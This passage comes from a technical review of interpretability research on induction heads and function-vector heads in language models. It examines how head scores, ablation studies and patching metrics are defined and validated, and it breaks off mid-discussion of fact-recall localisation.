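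The prefix-matching score is measured on repeated random tokens so that only the repetition can guide the head. In ordinary prose, a head might attend to the right word because that word would plausibly come next anyway. But using random tokens also limits the score, because it doesn't show what the head does in ordinary prose, where exact repeats are rarer and other information is available.

In one replication, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced the attention of induction heads in two-layer models with an idealised version that followed the simple rule, attending only to the first token and to exact matches. This recovered about 65 per cent of the loss caused by removing the head. Allowing matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10 per cent, so about a quarter of the effect came from something else, even in these very small models.

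### Behavioural and mechanistic induction heads

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) point out that a high prefix-matching score identifies only a "behavioural" induction head. A researcher has to verify the mechanism before calling the head a true induction head.

The usual mechanism needs two heads. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. When "Dr Okafor" appears, the position of "Okafor" then also carries the information that the previous token was "Dr". At the next "Dr", the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "Okafor" and copies it. Researchers can check for this mechanism in the weights by testing whether the induction head's keys use the previous-token head's output. Olsson and colleagues built a measure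 of this, and in their small attention-only models it correlated well with the prefix-matching score.

Induction heads may not work the same way in every model. There are signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token, such as "Dr", and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after it. Both mechanisms produce the same attention pattern and can get the same prefix-matching score. But they would depend on different earlier heads, so a researcher who wants to disable induction, or find out how it develops, has to know which one the model uses.

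Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that they didn't verify the mechanism in their own models. They left out the copying score, arguing that many heads copy and that a high prefix-matching score is a more specific sign of an induction head. Relying on the prefix-matching score is a reasonable way to avoid ordinary copying heads, but it doesn't exclude heads that attend to the right token and then lower its logit.

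### Choices that change the number

Papers that report "the induction score" often calculate different things. For example, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) puts a separator between the two copies and selects heads layer by layer. The table compares four procedures.

| Paper | Random tokens | Copies | Heads selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 | 4 | High on both prefix matching and copying |
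| Crosbie and Shutova | 50 | 4 | Top 1% and 3% of the model |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 | Top 1 to 300 heads |
| Sabry and Belz | 500 | 2 | Top 2% of each layer; also a threshold of 0.5 |

Longer sequences lower the prefix-matching score of a head that attends at random, which makes real induction easier to recognise. They also make the task harder, because the head has to find one position among a thousand or more. A head that matches reliably over 50 tokens may fail over 1,000, so a ranking of heads at one length may not hold at the other.

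The score depends on how the researcher normalises it. With four copies of the sequence, a token in the last copy has three earlier targets, and a head has a total attention of 1 to divide among them. If the researcher averages over every target separately, even a perfect head scores only about 0.5. If the researcher first adds up the attention on all of a token's targets, a perfect head scores 1. Olsson et al. and Crosbie and Shutova both describe their score as an average over attention values, but they report scores of up to 0.94 and 0.98, so they must have added up the attention on the targets or counted only one target per token.

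Different scales would also explain why two papers report such different scores for closely related models. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3 per cent of the heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more. Bajaj and colleagues report an average of 0.34 over the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their longer sequence is unlikely to be the reason, because spreading attention over more tokens should lower the scores. Whatever the cause, a threshold of 0.3 would select a few dozen heads in the first paper and most of the heads in the second.

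Many heads attend to the start of the text when the pattern they respond to is absent. Olsson and colleagues put a special start token before the sequence, and report that without one, some heads that match prefixes in real text got abnormally low scores.

A rule that labels a fixed percentage of heads as induction heads will always label some, even in a one-layer model, which can't form any. A fixed score threshold avoids this but may miss all the induction heads in a model that has them. In the 1-billion-parameter models Sabry and Belz trained, the highest scores were well below 0.5, yet removing the highest-scoring heads still hurt performance. Sabry and Belz selected the top 2 per cent of heads in each layer. Because their models have at most 24 heads per layer, this always meant one head per layer, or between 4 and 8 per cent of all heads, and it included layers where no head does induction.

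Another option is an elbow rule, which sorts the heads by score and sets the cutoff where the scores drop steeply. This works only if there is a steep drop. Olsson and colleagues found that scores separate less sharply in large models than in small ones, and Bajaj and colleagues found that most heads in their models had similar scores.

### Removing the heads that score highest

The claim that high-scoring heads matter for few-shot learning is an effect claim, and Crosbie and Shutova have run the best test of it so far. In Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304, they replaced the outputs of the top-scoring 1 or 3 per cent of heads with each head's average output over ordinary sentences. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers, because high-scoring heads cluster in certain layers and disabling any heads there might do damage.

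Some of their tasks were abstract. In one, the model has to label a string of letters "Foo" if it repeats a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it doesn't. In another, it has to tell pairs such as "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) from pairs such as "couch soldier" (furniture and a profession). The figures below are accuracies with ten examples in the prompt. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

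| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% | Top 3% removed | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Removing about ten heads from Llama nearly eliminated its ability to do the letter task. In the word-pair task, Crosbie and Shutova never gave the model an example from the same categories with the same words, so copying an earlier answer after an exact match wouldn't have been enough.

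The tests on ordinary language tasks measured how much ten examples improved accuracy compared with none. Removing the 1 per cent of heads in Llama with the highest prefix-matching scores reduced this benefit by 63.8 per cent on a task about whether sentences are subjective, against 11.8 per cent for random heads. After the same removal, the model did worse on a sentiment task with examples than without. On a hate-speech task, however, there was no clear difference between removing these heads and removing random ones.

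They then tried to show that these heads work through the induction pattern. They left the heads in place but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. Accuracy fell about as far as when they removed the heads, and often further in InternLM. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the letter tasks the block covered the labels, colons and line breaks of the earlier examples. A head that found the labels without prefix matching would have lost access to them too.

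So the score picks out heads that matter for few-shot learning in these two models. Crosbie and Shutova note that other mechanisms may matter too, and removing one set of heads can't rule that out. The experiment doesn't show that each selected head helps by doing induction. Some might also be function-vector heads, which pass on a summary of the task.

Bajaj and colleagues used a test closer to the literal definition of induction. They gave eight models, from four families, 500 common words in random order and then repeated the word from the middle of the list. If the model does induction, the word that followed it the first time should become the most likely continuation. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, this word's probability was 4.3 per cent with one high-scoring head removed and 1.4 per cent with 100 removed. In Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 0.42 to 0.02 per cent. Removing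 random heads usually raised the probability.

Llama-3.1-8B was an exception. Its heads had a higher average induction score than Qwen's, but the model barely favoured the following word, and removing heads changed little, possibly because some induction heads match on several tokens. The score comes from long repeats, in which many preceding tokens match, while this test offered only one matching token. In a second experiment, the prompt showed lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy a new list. Removing high-scoring heads impaired Llama's copying more than removing random ones.

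These removals were also much larger than Crosbie and Shutova's. A hundred heads is about a tenth of Llama's total. The effect didn't grow steadily with the number of heads removed. In Mistral, the probability was lower with 20 heads removed than with 40. The results support a claim about high-scoring heads as a group, but they provide little evidence about an individual head, such as the 60th on the list.

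### A check from the weights

All these studies calculate the score by running the model on text. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, looked for signs of induction without running the model. Many current models represent position by rotating the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on where the token is. Bento's statistic, ρ, compares a head's query-key matrix with and without this rotation at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and averages the squared size of the change relative to the unrotated matrix. If ρ is zero, distance has no effect on where the head attends. An induction head searches for a match at any distance, so it should have a low ρ.

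In four models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, heads with higher induction scores tended to have lower ρ, with rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.74. The ten heads with the highest induction scores in each model all had low ρ, ranking in the bottom 7 per cent in one model and the bottom 30 per cent in another.

Campbell and Fiske would call this convergent evidence, because the two methods share no prompts. But ρ, too, measures where a head attends and not what it writes, so the evidence covers only half of the construct. A low ρ isn't specific to induction either. Any head that searches by content should have one, including the duplicate-token heads of the IOI circuit, and Bento reports no correlation with a second kind of head. Bento concludes that a low ρ is necessary for induction but not sufficient. It is clearly not sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary rests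 on ten heads per model, and in the 7-billion-parameter model nearly a third of all heads would meet the condition.

Mechanistic Validity gives the most favourable overall verdict, rating induction heads as the strongest claim in the field because the evidence from behaviour, weights, path patching and training agrees. That is a fair summary of the work on small models. But its multitrait-multimethod matrix for induction has the words "high" and "low" where the correlations should be, and its second construct is "non-induction" instead of a different trait such as name moving. The matrix therefore can't show that the measures separate induction heads from other active heads. The page also describes the mechanism as having no redundancy, but later says that larger models have redundant induction heads.

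### Training a model to have more induction heads

If induction heads cause in-context learning, a change in training that produces more induction heads should improve in-context learning. Two groups have tested this and got different results.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training texts contributed most to the growth of particular heads in four small models, with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless repeated characters. When they retrained the models without these texts, which made up at most a tenth of the total, prefix-matching scores rose later. Duplicating the texts made the scores rise earlier. Removing or duplicating random texts had almost no effect. In-context learning, measured as the fall in loss later in a text, rose and fell with the scores.

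Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence, but they intervened on the texts, not the heads. A model trained on repetitive text might learn several ways to exploit repetition, including induction heads. Chen and colleagues accept that hidden common causes remain possible.

Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, and trained others on the same kind of text with short repetitive snippets mixed in. The snippets were 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens, the same tokens reversed, or a mixture of the two kinds. They added most snippets early in training and kept the total computation equal. In the two smaller sizes, the snippets made high-scoring heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number. Few-shot performance didn't improve. Averages over 14 standard benchmarks differed by about a point or less in the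 comparisons they highlight, and results on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word, were also similar.

At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text did best on the simple tasks. Sabry and Belz present this as further evidence that inducing a mechanism doesn't make it useful. But at that size the snippets hadn't increased induction. They counted 12 active induction heads in the ordinary model and 6 in the best snippet-trained model. So the model with more induction heads did better, as Olsson and colleagues would have predicted.

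The case against the score therefore depends on the smaller models, where the differences were slight (5 active heads against 3, and 8 against 7). The snippets also replaced ordinary text and made the models worse at predicting it. A small benefit from extra induction heads could have offset that loss and left few-shot performance unchanged.

Sabry and Belz also removed the top-scoring head in each layer and measured how performance on the simple tasks changed. They report that performance fell most in the ordinary models, and infer that these relied more on their induction heads. The table compares the ordinary models with those trained on forward copies.

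| Parameters | Ordinary text: top heads removed | Ordinary text: random heads | With snippets: top heads removed | With snippets: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

In every row, removing high-scoring heads did more harm than removing random ones, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. The comparison between training methods is less certain. Relative to the random control, the middle-sized model trained with snippets lost more (14.1 points) than the ordinary one (10.4). But in the smallest ordinary model, removing random heads improved the result by 17 per cent, so the noise is about as large as the differences between training methods.

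The two training studies may not conflict. Chen and colleagues mainly changed how early the heads formed, and the scores of their retrained models eventually reached similar levels. Their study measured in-context learning by loss while the heads were forming, whereas Sabry and Belz measured few-shot accuracy in finished models. The prefix-matching score could follow the loss measure closely during training and still be a poor guide to which of two finished models learns better from examples.

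## Induction heads, function-vector heads and few-shot learning

When Crosbie and Shutova removed the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, Llama-3-8B became much worse at learning from examples. But copying can't explain all few-shot learning. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model should answer "dirty", which isn't in the prompt for an induction head to copy. A rival account attributes few-shot learning to function-vector heads, which pass on a summary of the task (here, something like "give the opposite") for later layers to apply to the last word. If some heads score high on both measures, a researcher who removes "induction heads" may be removing function-vector heads without knowing it. The two labels therefore need a test of discriminant validity.

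### The function-vector score

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, defined the score with a form of activation patching. For one head and one task, such as antonyms, it works like this:

1. Give the model many prompts with correct examples, and average the head's output at the last token.
2. Make corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers, so that "hot" might be paired with "small". The format stays the same, but the examples no longer show the task.
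3. Run the model on a corrupted prompt and note the probability of the right answer.
4. Run it again with the head's output at the last token replaced by the average from step 1, and note the probability again.

effect = P(right answer, head replaced) − P(right answer, head left alone)

If the replacement raises the probability of "dirty" from 0.10 to 0.14, the effect is 0.04. The head's score is the average effect over many prompts and tasks. An effect of 0.04 would be large, since the highest-scoring head in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, averaged about 0.053.

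Todd and colleagues then summed the average outputs of GPT-J's ten highest-scoring heads, out of 448, to get a "function vector" for each task. They inserted this vector about a third of the way through the model as it processed a prompt with no examples. Accuracy across six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, counting only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. This is strong evidence that the ten heads together carry enough information to make the model perform the task.

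However, "summary of the task" is a slightly generous description of that information, because the heads seem to carry the task and its format together. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly unrelated when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. An antonym vector taken from French prompts pushed Llama 3.1 70B towards French antonyms. Todd and colleagues had found that their vectors worked with 20 other templates, but those templates changed only the wording and punctuation around the examples.

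### Two lists with few heads in common

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, computed prefix-matching and function-vector scores for every head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The models were four versions of GPT-2, Llama 2 7B, and seven models from Pythia, an open family with public snapshots from training. They measured prefix matching on 50 random tokens repeated once, and function-vector scores on simple word tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, such as naming a country's capital. They called the top 2 per cent of heads by prefix-matching score "induction heads" and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score "function-vector heads".

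In seven of the models, no head was on both lists, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two kinds of head are mostly distinct. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. If the scores were unrelated, both figures would be near the 50th percentile.

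The overlap figure is weak evidence because the lists are so short. In a model with 1,024 heads, each list has 20, and two lists of that length chosen at random would share no heads about two-thirds of the time. In GPT-2 small, each list has only three heads. The percentiles are more informative. In the 1,024-head model, a head between the 90th and 95th percentiles ranks roughly between 50th and 100th, which is too low for the list but well above most heads. So the two scores are related, but they rank different heads at the top.

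It isn't clear whether this relationship is specific to induction and function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with random heads, most of which score low on both measures. Name movers or duplicate-token heads might also score high on both. Campbell and Fiske's method would require testing at least one such additional construct before treating the correlation as a special link between induction and function vectors.

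### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt next removed heads by replacing each head's output with its average over their tasks, then measured few-shot accuracy with ten examples in the prompt. To avoid choosing and testing heads on the same tasks, they split Todd and colleagues' 37 tasks into 26 for computing function-vector scores and 11 for measuring accuracy. They added eight new tasks to the test set, making 19.

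Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance the most, particularly in larger models. Removing induction heads reduced it less, though more than removing random heads did. The two effects converged as more heads were removed. This is because, if function-vector heads rank in the top 5 to 10 per cent for induction, removing the top 10 per cent of heads by induction score also removes many function-vector heads.

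To separate the two, they used ablation with exclusion. In a model with 1,024 heads, the procedure is:

1. Rank all the heads by each score and mark the top 20 on each list.
2. To test induction, cross the 20 marked function-vector heads off the induction ranking, and remove the highest-scoring heads that are left.
3. To test function vectors, cross the 20 marked induction heads off the function-vector ranking, and do the same.
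4. Compare each result with the effect of removing the same number of random heads, for removals of between 1 and 20 per cent of the model.

Keeping the main function-vector heads in place changed the result for induction heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the main induction heads still reduced it a lot. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds mattered about equally.

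Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies, including Crosbie and Shutova's, credited induction heads with the work of heads that are also function-vector heads. That may be right, but their own overlap figures make it less obvious. Where no head is on both lists, excluding shared heads changes nothing until the researcher removes more than 2 per cent of the heads. Crosbie and Shutova seriously damaged Llama-3-8B's performance by removing 1 per cent. Shared heads could explain this if the lists overlap in that model, which Yin and Steinhardt didn't test, or if heads just below the cut-off also help perform the task. The tasks also differed. Crosbie and Shutova saw the most damage when the model had to recognise repeated letters, a task that suits induction in a way that naming capitals does not.

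Removing a group of heads may do no more harm than removing random heads, even if the group contains heads that matter. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models that had to infer a rule from labelled pairs of numbers. In the 410-million-parameter model, removing eight heads that supported the right answer on one set of rules cut its lead by 0.25 nats. Removing six heads that opposed the right answer increased its lead by 0.29 nats, and removing all 14 left it unchanged. The prefix-matching score doesn't distinguish heads that support the right answer from heads that oppose it. The function-vector score does, because it is negative for a head that lowers the right answer's probability. A list of induction heads could therefore contain heads whose effects cancel out, which is much less likely for a list of function-vector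 heads.

The Pythia snapshots also complicate the claim that function-vector heads drive few-shot learning. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early on, which then fell. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may still do induction alongside other things, which would lower their prefix-matching scores even though they hadn't lost the original function.

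### Two things called in-context learning

Researchers use "in-context learning" to mean either few-shot accuracy or the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which is Olsson and colleagues' measure. Yin and Steinhardt call the second quantity the token-loss difference, and they think confusion between the two explains most of the apparent conflict between their results and the earlier ones.

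Their ablations gave nearly the opposite result for the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the two effects became closer in size as models grew. In the smallest models, neither ablation had a clear effect.

This doesn't mean that function-vector heads are unimportant for predicting ordinary text. The measure is a difference, so damage that is equal at both positions cancels out, as in this example with invented numbers:

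| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Function-vector heads removed | 3.30 | 2.92 | 0.38 |
| Induction heads removed | 3.05 | 2.80 | 0.25 |

Removing function-vector heads raises this model's loss at both positions more than removing induction heads does, but it hardly changes the token-loss difference.

Real models show the same pattern. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations with exclusion in three models of about 3 billion parameters and measured the loss at each position. Removing induction heads did more harm as the text got longer, while the harm from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off. In the ordinary model, function-vector heads still mattered more even late in the text, although removing induction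 heads reduced the token-loss difference more.

Their other two models reused layers. One started small and grew by copying blocks of layers during training, and the other ran the same block twice. In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. But when Kapl and colleagues removed larger numbers of induction heads, the models that reused layers lost more few-shot performance than the ordinary one. How much induction heads matter for few-shot learning therefore depends partly on how the model was built, and a result from Pythia and GPT-2 may not hold in other models.

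### When a difference of method looks like a difference of construct

The prefix-matching score comes from attention, and the function-vector score comes from an intervention. In a multitrait-multimethod matrix, their correlation would be among those between different constructs measured by different methods, which should be the lowest in the table. A low correlation would be expected if induction and function vectors are different things, but also if they are the same thing and attention scores agree poorly with interventions. The scores also use different prompts, with random tokens for prefix matching and meaningful words for function vectors.

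Todd and colleagues found that three of GPT-J's top ten function-vector heads also had fairly high prefix-matching scores (0.49, 0.56 and 0.31). On few-shot prompts, the ten heads attended most strongly to the answers in the examples, which is roughly where an induction head would attend. Several of the ten stopped behaving like induction heads on random text. An attention score computed on few-shot prompts might have classified them as induction heads.

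The same problem affects the ablations. The function-vector score selects heads for their effect on few-shot answers, and Yin and Steinhardt then tested whether removing those heads affects few-shot answers. They used separate tasks for selection and testing, which prevents the most direct circularity, but both steps still intervene on prompts of the same form. The prefix-matching score is computed from attention on random tokens, so it is harder to predict from it how an intervention will affect prompts made of meaningful words. A fairer comparison would select induction heads by intervention too.

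The difference in method can't explain everything, though. The prefix-matching score was the better predictor of the token-loss difference, which would not have happened if attention scores were simply bad at predicting the effects of interventions.

### Two kinds of copying, each measured twice

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) used both attention and intervention to measure token copying, in which a head copies the exact next token, and concept copying, in which it copies a whole word or name. Their example is "waxwing", which a model may process as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". They expected a token-copying head to attend to "w" and a concept-copying head to attend to "wing", because models tend to gather a word's meaning at its last token.

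For the intervention scores, the clean prompt contains a random sequence twice, and the corrupted prompt replaces the first copy with other tokens so that there is nothing to copy. The researchers patch one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, at the position just before the item to be copied. The token-copying score is the rise in the probability of the next random token. For concept copying, the item is a real name of several tokens, and the score is the rise in the probability of its second token, such as "ax" after "w". The prompt already contains "w" at that point, so a head that had passed on only "w" would do little to raise the probability of "ax".

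For the attention scores, they measured attention from the same position to the next token or to the last token of the name. They weighted the attention by the length of each token's value vector, so that attending to a token adds little to a head's score if the head takes almost nothing from it.

They computed these scores for every head in four models. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B as a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Correlations between two methods of measuring the same construct are in bold.

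| | Token copying, attention | Concept copying, attention | Token copying, intervention | Concept copying, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token copying, attention | (not reported) | | | |
| Concept copying, attention | Not reported | (not reported) | | |
| Token copying, intervention | **0.63** | Not reported | (not reported) | |
| Concept copying, intervention | Not reported | **0.44** | Negative, no figure | (not reported) |

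Both correlations in bold are clearly above zero, so the measures pass the test of convergent validity. The negative correlation between the two intervention scores also supports the measures, because a shared method would normally raise it. This correlation was also negative in two of the other three models and absent in the third.

The empty cells prevent the rest of Campbell and Fiske's test. The second check requires the two correlations between measures that differ in both construct and method, and both are missing. The third also requires the correlation between the two attention scores, which could well be high. For example, head 11.2 in Llama 2 7B is the third-best token copier but also attends strongly to the ends of words. Without the measures' reliabilities, nobody can tell how much noise has lowered the correlations.

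The correlations that do exist should be treated with some caution. Feucht and colleagues describe the scatterplots as noisy. In Llama 2 7B, head 14.1 has a concept-copying score about ten times as high as the next head's, and an outlier that extreme can change a Pearson correlation considerably. Even this score is only 0.0011, about a tenth of a percentage point of probability.

Their ablations make the distinction more convincing. The researchers gave the models a list of ten words and a second list to complete, which contained translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies of those words. In Llama 2 7B, removing token-copying heads ruined the copying of nonsense but left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact. Removing concept-copying heads had the reverse effect. With 32 token-copying heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated word for word.

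In Pythia-6.9B, unlike the other models, removing the token-copying heads also damaged performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of copying may not have fully separated in this model because it was trained on much less text. Yin and Steinhardt tested the same model and found that induction heads contributed little to few-shot accuracy when the main function-vector heads were kept. The results may be compatible, since the tasks differ and Feucht and colleagues didn't exclude function-vector heads from the heads they removed. But Feucht and colleagues also chose their heads by intervention, and we would expect this disagreement if attention scores miss some of the heads that matter.

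Concept-copying heads are harder to distinguish from function-vector heads. The two scores had weak positive correlations in all four models, and in each of the two Llama models, one head ranked highest on both scores. Feucht and colleagues separated the two types by patching heads between translation prompts. Patching concept-copying heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one made Llama 2 7B output the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Patching function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one changed the output language from Russian to English but kept the meaning. However, patching function-vector heads between the first pair of prompts did not change the output language from Chinese to Italian, so this part of the distinction depends on the languages.

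### Symbolic induction and function vectors

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a more abstract kind of induction in Llama3-70B. The model sees groups of arbitrary words that follow a rule, such as "lamp tree lamp" and "moon cat moon", and has to complete "door cup". In their account, symbolic induction heads predict that the group's first word should come next, and retrieval heads then look up that word. These are not the retrieval heads from the needle tests. Yang and colleagues found both kinds of head by patching heads between prompts that differed in either the rule or the words, and compared the symbolic induction score with three other scores.

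| Compared with | Method of the other score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix matching | Attention, on random tokens | 0.13 |
| Function-vector score | Intervention, on the same kind of rule | 0.82 |
| Retrieval score | Intervention, on the same kind of rule | Largely unrelated, no figure |

They conclude that symbolic induction heads are distinct from ordinary induction heads and essentially the same as function-vector heads. The first two rows alone wouldn't justify this, because their scores agree only when they share a method, as they would if the agreement were an artefact of the method. Noise probably doesn't explain the low figure of 0.13, even though the patching scores came from only 20 prompts. If both scores had a reliability of just 0.5, correcting for it would raise the figure only to 0.26.

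The retrieval heads help to rule out the artefact. Yang and colleagues found them by patching at the same position in the same task, so if the method alone produced high correlations, the retrieval score should have correlated with the symbolic induction score too. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) also uses an intervention, path patching, to identify heads that add one to the answer when the examples are sums with answers one too high. It reports that these heads and function-vector heads are "two disjoint sets". Interventions can therefore tell some kinds of head apart.

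A later experiment supports the link between symbolic induction and function vectors without relying on a correlation. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, inserted a function vector into a smaller model, Gemma 2-2B, as it processed a prompt with no examples, then disabled one kind of head at a time.

| Rule | No vector | Vector inserted | Vector, symbolic induction heads disabled | Vector, retrieval heads disabled |
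|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first word | 1% | 86% | 65% | 13% |
| Repeat the second word | 11% | 89% | 89% | 29% |

The vector could replace the symbolic induction heads completely for one rule and partly for the other, but it was of little use without the retrieval heads. Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get these results, so they show what it can do at an unusual strength. Still, the results are hard to explain if function vectors and symbolic induction are unrelated. For this task, the two terms probably refer to largely the same mechanism.

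The case for separating function-vector heads from ordinary induction heads is less complete. The two kinds of head have different effects on few-shot accuracy and on the token-loss difference, but every direct comparison of their scores described here is between an attention score and an intervention score. Feucht and colleagues had an intervention score for token copying and function-vector scores for the same four models. They report the correlation between function-vector and concept-copying scores, but not the one between function-vector and token-copying scores, which would have compared the two kinds of head using intervention scores for both.

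## Logit difference or probability as the measure of a patch

Todd and colleagues scored function-vector heads by the change in the probability of the right answer, whereas most work on the IOI task uses the logit difference. The choice of measure can affect which heads get a label, and a researcher can calculate both from the same patched run with almost no extra computation.

### Five measures of one run

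In the sentence about John and Mary, the right answer is "Mary". After patching a head, a researcher can compare the patched run with the corrupted run in at least five ways.

- Probability is the chance the model gives to "Mary". The effect is the probability in the patched run minus the probability in the corrupted run.
- Log-probability is the natural logarithm of that chance. It tracks proportional changes, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8.
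- Logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Researchers usually report the effect as the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch closes.
- KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far the model's whole output is from its output in the clean run. For each token t, it takes P_clean(t) × log(P_clean(t) ÷ P_patched(t)), and it adds these up over the vocabulary. The effect of a patch is the amount by which it reduces this distance.
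- Accuracy is the share of prompts on which "Mary" is the model's top answer.

These measures respond differently to the same push. If "Mary" and "John" were the only possible answers, the probability of "Mary" would depend only on the logit difference, d:

P(Mary) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose a head always adds 2 to d. The table shows what this does from three starting points.

| Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Rise in log-probability | Top answer |
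|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −2 | 0.02 to 0.12 | 1.89 | Wrong, stays wrong |
| −1 to +1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 1.00 | Wrong, becomes right |
| +4 to +6 | 0.982 to 0.998 | 0.02 | Right, stays right |

The head does the same thing in all three rows, but its effect on probability is 0.10, 0.46 or less than 0.02. Log-probability works well as a measure when the right answer is unlikely, but levels off as the answer approaches certainty. Accuracy gives the head full credit in the middle row and none in the other two. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that many components usually contribute to an answer, and accuracy can give all the credit to whichever one happens to push the model over the threshold.

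### Heads that lower the right answer

Probability can't fall below zero, which makes it a poor measure of heads that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda found this problem with the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10. In their corrupted run, the right answer, "Mary", had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could have an average effect below −0.03.

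The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so a negative head had to score −0.027 or lower to pass the two-standard-deviation cut-off. Head 11.10 missed it with a score of −0.022, even though it had removed nearly three-quarters of the remaining probability. It would have needed to remove about nine-tenths. Only head 10.7 passed with probability as the measure, but both heads passed with logit difference, which has no floor.

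The problem gets worse as the corruption gets stronger. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. They could then detect neither negative head using probability, but still could using logit difference. When they corrupted the prompt with random noise instead, the original answer kept a probability of 0.13, and they could detect both heads using probability.

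On the standard IOI corruption, the metric matters only for negative heads, since all three metrics they tested picked out the same five positive heads. The lists they report for other experiments differ more. The table shows how many heads each metric detected, and the last column gives the overlap between the first two lists (heads on both ÷ heads on either).

| Experiment | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence | Overlap, logit difference and probability |
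|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, second "John" changed | 7 | 6 | 7 | 0.86 |
| IOI, first "John" and "Mary" changed | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Completing a date range with a later year | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Completing the documentation of a Python function | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0.29 |

(The last row comes from a small attention-only model and counts a head once for each position where it matters.)

Probability detects fewer heads than logit difference, but every head on a probability list is also on the matching logit-difference list. The detection rule may be partly responsible for the shorter lists, because it compares each head's effect with the spread of all the effects. When a metric gives a few heads very large effects, that spread increases and the cut-off becomes harder for other heads to reach.

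KL divergence can also miss heads, as it did with both negative name movers in the second experiment. A floor can't be the reason, because a patch can increase the distance from the clean output without limit. Zhang and Nanda don't explain this result.

### A change in the apparent location

The metric can also change where in the model an ability seems to be. Kevin Meng and colleagues argued in 2022 that language models recall facts at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in". Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) by patching five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time at each token. They divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

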